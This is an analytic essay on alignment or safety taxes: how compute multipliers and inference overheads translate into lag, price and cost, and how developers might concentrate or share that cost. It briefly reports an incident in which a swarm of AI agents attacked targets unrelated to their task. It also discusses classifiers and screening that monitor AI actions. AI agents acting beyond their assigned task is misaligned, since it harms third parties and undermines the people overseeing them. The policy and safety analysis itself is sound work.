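With estimates of algorithmic progress that differ 25-fold, the lag from a tenfold multiplier ranges from 5 to 12 months if compute keeps growing and from 7 to 40 months if compute is frozen. A company can therefore quote a lag with some confidence while training runs are growing, but with very little if they stop growing.

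The data of Ho and colleagues also provide a check that doesn't require an estimate of algorithmic progress. Capability on their scale rises by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, and the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. A tenfold multiplier corresponds to 0.168 · ln 10, or 0.39 units, which the frontier gains in 8.4 months. The slopes of the individual Llama families give 6 to 10 months. These estimates agree well with the first three rows of the table, but they rely on the same Llama models and the same assumption that the slope doesn't change with scale.

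The compute part of g is less certain than it was. Growth in pre-training compute seems to have slowed since 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times in a year. If training compute grew only that fast while algorithms improved threefold a year, g would be 7.8, and multipliers of 2 and 10 would convert to 4 and 13 months of lag.

The frozen-compute columns may be too optimistic because they assume that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without larger training runs, and some improvements help only at larger scale. The Gradient Updates article considers this a possible bottleneck, though it calls the evidence shaky. Progress in algorithms also depends on research staff. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at frontier laboratories grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and that each doubling of cumulative research input makes AI about 2.1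 times as efficient. If hiring slowed along with chip purchases, algorithms would improve more slowly, and 25 months would be an underestimate.

### From inference overhead to months of price

An inference overhead converts in the same way, with falling prices in place of growing compute. If the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of p each year and a constraint adds a share o to the running cost,

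price lag in years = ln(1 + o) / ln p.

The result is the price lag, which is how long ago an equally capable unconstrained model cost what the constrained one costs now. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5 to 10 times a year. At those rates, an overhead of 25 percent equals a price lag of 1.2 to 1.7 months. Anthropic's later classifiers, with an overhead of about 1 percent, have a price lag of about two days.

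A price lag is easy to confuse with a capability lag, but the model with the overhead is as capable as frontier models. Its customers pay roughly what they would have paid for the same capability some weeks earlier. The conversion also assumes that the developer passes the whole overhead on to customers.

Some estimates show prices falling faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell 13-fold each year. At that rate, the 25 percent overhead equals one month of falling prices. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that the tracked prices begin in 2023 and that earlier years are an extrapolation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the cost of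 a newly reached score drops 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter after two years. The same overhead is therefore worth about 0.6 months on a new capability and 1.7 months on one first reached two years ago.

Prices fall much more slowly on a broader measure. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) joins 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale to estimate the change in price per token at constant quality. From January 2025 to July 2026, the natural log of that price fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40 percent a year. At that rate, the 25 percent overhead is a price lag of 5.3 months. Zhu's estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the treatment of errors in the scale and the choice of benchmarks, which gives lags of 8 to 3 months. The quality-adjusted price didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. If that continued, no earlier date would match the constrained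 model's price, and the formula would give no usable answer.

The price per completed task would be a better guide, since using more tokens can offset a lower price per token. An August 2026 version of Zhu's paper included a result for the price per task, but the November revision withdraws it because the data can't distinguish a rise from a fall. One series rises by 0.31 a year, another rises by 0.79 and a third falls by 0.48, all with intervals that include zero. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month.

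Zhu's index and the 13-fold estimate can both be right, because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the price of whichever model is cheapest at a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu's data on completed tasks include only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't be used to test the faster, 13-fold estimate. A developer should use the faster rate if its customers switch to the cheapest adequate model, and the slower rate, which gives a longer lag, if they compare list prices across the market.

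### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

A developer can also make up for weaker training with more computation at inference. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, worked out early exchange rates for several techniques, which the table restates as factors.

| Technique | Change in training compute | Change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
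| Train a smaller model on more text | up to 16 times more | up to 5 times less |
| Prune unneeded weights and retrain | about 5 times more | about 10 times less |
| Search more moves in a board game | 10 times less | about 40 times more |
| Draw many answers, expensive to check | 10 times less | about 28 times more |
| Draw many answers, cheap to check | 1,000 times less | 1 million times more |

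The first row follows from the operation counts. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and running it takes about 2N per token. Reducing N lowers the compute needed for every use, and increasing D makes up for the lost quality. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, far more than it would have used by following the rule for minimising training compute. If a model has many users, the compute saved in running it exceeds the extra compute spent on training.

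For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected developers to save a factor of 10 in training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. If that exchange rate holds at every size, a constraint with multiplier k can be offset with k to k² times the inference compute, so a multiplier of 2 would take 2 to 4 times as much. They excluded tasks that need specific factual knowledge, such as knowledge of subjects that a data filter removes.

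Later writers have mostly repeated these rates. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that ten times the inference often equals 3 to 10 times the pre-training, but it cites Villalobos and Atkinson for this, so it adds little independent support. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides a new check using reasoning models. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models in one band of training compute needed 111,300 inference tokens, while models trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million. MIRI calls the difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but its token counts give a factor of 14. The smaller models probably also use fewer operations per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, inference compute rises only about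 4.5-fold, which is less than the 2023 estimate implies for the same cut in training compute.

Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* gives the example of a developer that uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model and another 10^26 FLOP to run it. A further 10^26 FLOP doubles its output, whether the developer runs twice as many copies or trains a better model that needs less inference. This tradeoff between training and inference holds over a few orders of magnitude at most. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* adds that extra inference is often the more efficient use of compute for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference. Some other tasks become possible only after more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, however much inference the developer adds.

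### What tenfold effective compute buys

For AI systems that do research, Greenblatt converts effective compute into the number, speed and skill of AI workers. Once AI systems match top human professionals, he guesses, ten times the effective compute could bring three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and ranking 20 times higher among people in its field (50th best instead of 1,000th, for example). He prefers to measure the gain in skill as about 1.2 standard deviations, because he thinks ranks understate progress beyond the best humans.

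The skill estimate comes partly from exams. GPT-4 scored about 1.2 standard deviations above GPT-3.5 on the law school admission test and 0.5 above it on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT. He estimates that the two models differ in effective compute by a factor of 10 to 30. He calls the whole account speculative and the error bars huge.

His figures can be read in reverse to show what a developer would lose under a constraint with multiplier k. At k = 10, it would have a third as many AI researchers, each a fifth slower and 1.2 standard deviations less skilled. At k = 2, it would have 28 percent fewer, each about 7 percent slower and 0.4 standard deviations less skilled. The developer could choose a different mix, such as far fewer researchers with the same skill.

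If a constraint triples inference compute, a developer with a fixed number of chips can run a third as many copies at the same speed and skill. A company that wants its AI to make research discoveries is therefore better off with tripled inference compute than with a tenfold training multiplier, which reduces the number of copies by as much and also makes them much slower and less skilled.

### Two constraints priced in every unit

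In this invented example, a company plans a $200 million training run and expects to spend $5 billion a year on inference. Constraint A multiplies the training compute it needs by 10 without changing inference, and Constraint B triples the inference bill without changing training. These amounts are modest compared with a leading developer's spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

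| Unit | Constraint A | Constraint B | Which looks cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 10 | 1 | B |
| Inference overhead | none | 200 percent | A |
| Extra money in the first year | $1.8 billion | $10 billion | A |
| Capability lag if the company can't get more chips | about 10 months | none | B |
| Price lag, with all costs spread over a year's use | about 2 months | 6 to 8 months | A |

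If the company can buy the chips, A is clearly the better choice. It costs $1.8 billion for one model, and B's cost passes that after little more than two months of service. If chips aren't for sale, A leaves the company with a model ten months behind the frontier, while B leaves it with a frontier model that can answer only a third as many requests. Running the existing chips for longer wouldn't close the gap under A, because a three-month training run would take 30 months, and the frontier would have moved far ahead by then.

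Whether A or B costs less money also depends on how much people use the model. Extra training adds (k − 1) times the price of the run, and extra inference adds the overhead times the inference bill. With the figures above, the two amounts are equal when the annual inference bill is $0.9 billion. If only the company's own researchers use the model and the annual bill is $100 million, B would add $200 million and A would still add $1.8 billion.

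The company also pays for A again with each new model. According to the Hindustan Times article, frontier training costs grow about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a successor trained a year later would cost $700 million without the constraint and $6.3 billion more with it. B's cost grows with the inference bill. If that bill only doubled each year, A would become the more expensive constraint by the fifth year.

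The comparison price matters for B too. Tripled inference looks prohibitive against a rival that sells an equally good model without the constraint. But Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their abilities for roughly 3 percent of the human cost. Tripling that brings it to about 9 percent, and a customer choosing between the model and an employee would probably still choose the model.

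### Why the units must not be added

The $1.8 billion and the ten months measure the same loss in different units. The company can spend an extra $1.8 billion to run ten times the baseline compute and have no lag, or spend nothing extra and accept the ten-month lag. If it buys only part of the extra compute, for a run m times the baseline's size, it pays (m − 1) times $200 million and still has a lag of ln(k/m)/ln g.

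| Size of the training run | Extra money | Multiplier still unpaid | Remaining lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the baseline | none | 10 | 10 months |
| 2 times | $0.2 billion | 5 | 7 months |
| 5 times | $0.8 billion | 2 | 3 months |
| 10 times | $1.8 billion | none | none |

The first doubling removes three months of lag for $0.2 billion. The last one, from 5 to 10 times the baseline, removes another three months for $1 billion. A company that values a month of lead at $200 million should therefore stop at about five times the baseline, which leaves it with a tax of $0.8 billion and three months of lag. It can report both figures because each covers a different part of the loss, but a company that reported $1.8 billion and ten months together would be counting the whole loss twice.

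Extra inference compute can also replace some of the extra training. At the exchange rates above, the company could close the last twofold gap by using 2 to 4 times the inference compute. That would add $5 billion to $15 billion a year to its customers' bill, while the extra training would cost $1 billion. For an internal project with an inference bill of $20 million, closing the same gap would cost only $20 million to $60 million. A sensible developer might therefore leave the public model three months behind and use more inference for its own research.

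Constraint B allows the opposite exchange. Suppose its overhead comes from drawing three answers where the baseline draws one. The company could train a smaller model on more text and cut the cost of each answer to a third, which at Villalobos and Atkinson's rates takes about 6.6 times the training compute, or $1.1 billion more. Its inference bill would return to $5 billion. But the unconstrained company could make the same change and cut its own bill to $1.7 billion. Measured against that better baseline, the tax is about $3.3 billion a year. The $10 billion figure holds only if the baseline developer overlooks this cheap saving. If the overhead came from a separate classifier, a smaller main model would not reduce it.

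## Which tasks are taxed and which rivals pay the same

In the last example, the company's constraint taxed every model or every request, and its rivals were not taxed. In practice, a developer may need heavy safety spending only at some capability levels or on some tasks, and its rivals may be taxed too. The same constraint can then impose a very different tax.

### The tax at each level of capability

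People describe alignment both as a problem that researchers will solve and as an ongoing tax on developers. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) combines these views. For a technology that becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful, each capability level C requires some safety level S to avert the danger. The safety tax function gives the required S for each C.

Some problems are "once-and-done", so S stops rising once someone finds the solution. For example, builders can use fire-resistant materials in much larger buildings than the inventors had in mind. Other problems are ongoing. In computer security, S keeps rising because new infrastructure gives attackers new ways in. Most problems have features of both. Error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals but permanently reduce efficiency a little, and defenders can often fix a particular vulnerability for good.

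Cotton-Barratt measures both S and C by the work that would normally achieve them, in a common unit such as dollars or researcher-months, so the tax is a ratio. With a constant 10 percent tax, 10 cents of safety spending per dollar of capability spending is enough at every level. If extra training compute counts as safety spending, a constraint that doubles the compute for a $200 million run is a 100 percent tax on that run.

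The ratio probably isn't constant. Cotton-Barratt expects it to start low, because a weak technology needs little safety work, and to settle at a fixed level once there is nothing important left to discover about the technology. In between, it should peak, because developers have to pay for safety research as well as the safety measures themselves. Any single figure for the tax, in whatever unit, is therefore its value at one level of capability.

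### The same average with a different peak

Suppose a technology passes through five stages, and a developer spends $10 billion on capabilities in each. The table shows how much safety spending two hypothetical tax functions require, as a percentage of capability spending.

| Stage | Steady tax | Peaked tax | Peaked tax, running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 15 |
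| 4 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Both taxes come to $5 billion over the five stages. A developer that can spend at most 15 percent without losing its investors will pay the steady tax throughout. At stage 3 of the peaked tax, it needs $4 billion but can spend only $1.5 billion, so it either stops or continues without enough safety work. Someone who knew only the 10 percent average would expect it to pay in both cases.

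The last column also shows how the peak can be hard to see on a graph. Cotton-Barratt's function uses total investment to date, so the 40 percent stage appears as about 15 percent. A regulator who wants to know whether companies will pay should look at the spending each stage requires.

The developer could try to save its $2.6 billion of unused allowance from the first two stages, which is just enough to cover the $2.5 billion shortfall at stage 3. But as Cotton-Barratt points out, researchers may be unable to do some kinds of safety work in advance because the work can't start until a certain capability exists.

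He guesses that whether developers can coordinate to pay the tax depends most on how high it peaks, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles. A tax that never exceeds 0.1 percent should be fairly easy to pay, while one that reaches 1,000 times capability spending would take very serious coordination. If capabilities arrive in jumps, nearly all new work may have to go into safety for a while after each jump.

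In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expects the safety tax to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks that systems about as smart as humans would struggle to build an independent power base, and that researchers will have worked out much of the general theory of alignment before strong superintelligence arrives. In between, AI may automate capability research much faster than safety research, partly because capability progress is easier to measure. He isn't very confident in any of this, but if he is right, a tax measured on today's models could be far below the one that determines whether developers keep aligning their systems.

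### Paying only for the risky actions

The usual objection to expensive safety measures is that a rival without them will charge less. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, replies that the objection assumes the developer pays on every action. If risky actions take a share f of the compute and the safe treatment costs k times as much, the overhead on the whole system is

f · (k − 1).

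A treatment that makes 1 percent of actions cost 10 times as much adds 0.01 × 9, or 9 percent, to the total cost. In Gooen's example, a hundredfold cost on 0.1 percent of actions adds about 10 percent. Both figures assume that, before treatment, a risky action takes as much compute as an ordinary one. If the riskiest 1 percent are long jobs that take 5 percent of the compute, the tenfold treatment adds 45 percent.

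A company could use the extra compute on checks while the model runs, or give risky work to a model that its developer has vetted more heavily or built to be more transparent. Gooen also suggests restricting some decisions in AI development to a specific set of expensive, vetted agents, perhaps with government approval.

All this requires the company to know which actions are risky before the AI takes them. Suppose a screening system catches 90 percent of the risky actions, leaving the rest untreated, and wrongly flags 2 percent of the ordinary ones. With the tenfold treatment, the overhead rises from 9 to 26 percent. With Gooen's hundredfold treatment, it rises from 10 to about 207 percent, because false alarms outnumber real ones by 22 to 1. Even if the screen caught every risky action, the overhead of the hundredfold treatment would pass 20 percent once the screen wrongly flagged more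 than about one ordinary action in a thousand. The screen has to be more accurate when risky actions are rarer and the treatment adds more overhead per action.

Existing systems give some idea of the difficulty. The first stage of Anthropic's production classifiers sends 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier. Using ten times the usual compute on that share would increase total compute by about 50 percent, although Anthropic may have chosen a loose threshold because its second stage uses little compute.

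Gooen's other way of isolating risk, limiting access, avoids much of this problem. Companies give a few trusted employees access to the bank account, and everyone else files a request. Similarly, if only certain AI agents can touch a production database, the company knows in advance which actions to apply safety measures to, though everyone who has to file a request faces some delay.

One commenter on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked what the "top n%" of tasks was a percentage of. The commenter said that if it meant risk, companies already run classifiers on every prompt, and if it meant capability, they already put fewer controls on weaker models. A reply said that existing classifiers mainly refuse openly hazardous questions, such as how to build a bomb, whereas the proposal concerns legitimate work where a mistake would be very serious, such as changes to a database for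 a nuclear weapons programme.

Gooen accepts that concentration would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, but doesn't expect it to be. A 2026 incident makes that less safe to assume. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. A developer that sorted actions by assigned task would have caught this only by treating the whole exercise as risky. Anthropic plans broader coverage of its own AI development, logging all critical activities and having AI analyse the logs. A light check on everything could work alongside heavier treatment of a few actions, but its overhead would add to Gooen's 10 percent.

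Concentrating the tax on a few tasks also reduces inference overhead more than training overhead. Gao and colleagues estimated that their readable, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of ordinary models. If a company used such a model for 0.1 percent of its actions, its inference overhead would fall to between 10 and 100 percent. But it would still need at least 100 times the training compute to make the readable model as capable as its main one.

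### A tax on safety research

A developer can also concentrate the tax on work done for a particular purpose. Leike's example in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* is alignment research done by AI, where a 1,000 percent tax raises the cost of the work from 1 to 11 percent of a model's development cost. He would also accept a hundredfold tax in some cases, but the same work would then cost as much as developing the model. A tax that high looks affordable only if the untaxed work is much cheaper, such as 0.1 percent of development cost, which the tax would raise to 10 percent.

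His condition that the tax mustn't rise much between generations is also demanding. If the tax started at 1,000 percent and tripled with each new model, the same 1 percent of work would take 11 percent of development cost, then 31, then 91. A tax that applies only to AI doing safety research also makes that research more expensive relative to capability research, so the developer has to spend more on safety to keep up. Cotton-Barratt expects the required safety tax to rise if developers automate capability research faster than safety research, and to fall if they do the reverse.

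### One developer pays, or all of them do

Suppose four equally capable developers each plan a $200 million training run and earn $10 billion a year. A safety rule doubles the training compute they need and raises the cost of serving customers by 10 percent, which they pass on in full. Assume demand for a developer's model has an elasticity of 5 if it raises its price alone, because customers can switch, and 1.1 if all four raise prices, in line with the estimates Gan cites for language-model tokens.

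| Measure | One developer pays | All four pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 2 | 2 |
| Inference overhead | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Extra training bill, if the payers buy the compute | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion in total |
| Lag behind the best rival, if they don't | 3 months | none |
| Extra wait for customers who want the best model, if they don't | none | 3 months |
| Revenue that each payer loses through the higher price | $3.2 billion a year | $0.1 billion a year |

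The multiplier and the inference overhead are the same in both columns, so a regulator can use them to compare constraints without guessing what rivals will do. Capability lag and lost revenue are more useful to a company deciding alone.

When all four developers adopt the constraint, a chart of released models won't show the lag, because nobody has released an unconstrained model for comparison. Customers still get each capability three months later, but that delay has to be estimated from test runs with and without the constraint, or from the conversion formulas. Each developer also still needs the extra compute, which may cost more if all four bid for the same chips.

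The revenue figure depends on what customers would do without AI. If they can easily manage without it, and the market-wide elasticity is 2, each developer loses $0.9 billion. If their alternative is a human employee who costs many times as much, they may hardly notice the higher price.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, claims that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI. The table supports this for the lag between participants, and mostly for revenue. But patients might wait longer for cures, since Amodei hopes for an extra year or two and believes AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. Investors could also lose heavily even if no company fell behind its rivals, because the AI narrative now underpins roughly 40 percent of the stock market, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's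 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's commitments already depend partly on whether its rivals adopt similar safeguards. Anthropic (2026) said in February that it had introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons on its own and "at reasonable costs", but that stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had earlier presented some of those recommendations as unilateral commitments.

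The policy also has conditional promises for models that could automate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so its lead in months limits how much tax it will accept. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them and delay as long as that takes. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay. In this last case, the extra compute or money the competitor spends on the safeguard matters most.

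Even if all the leading companies accept an alignment tax, important rivals may not. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are four to six months behind the frontier on average, depending on how the gap is measured. If every closed developer accepted a 10-month lag and open-weight developers kept their pace, the closed models would end up four to six months behind the open ones. The gap might be smaller in practice, since open-weight developers may depend partly on copying closed models. American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead, Axios reports. Amodei therefore wants any slowdown to come with limits on chip exports and stronger protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

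Companies would also have to trust one another. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a credible slowdown needs several leading labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. Training runs are easy to hide, and whoever continues could take the lead. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation with speed limits on AI self-improvement and a managed pace for the frontier.

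An alignment tax can also spread from one company to its rivals without a law. Amodei says that when new recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic reports that some other developers have introduced classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. As rivals adopt the same measure, the first company's price disadvantage shrinks, although every company still pays for the compute.
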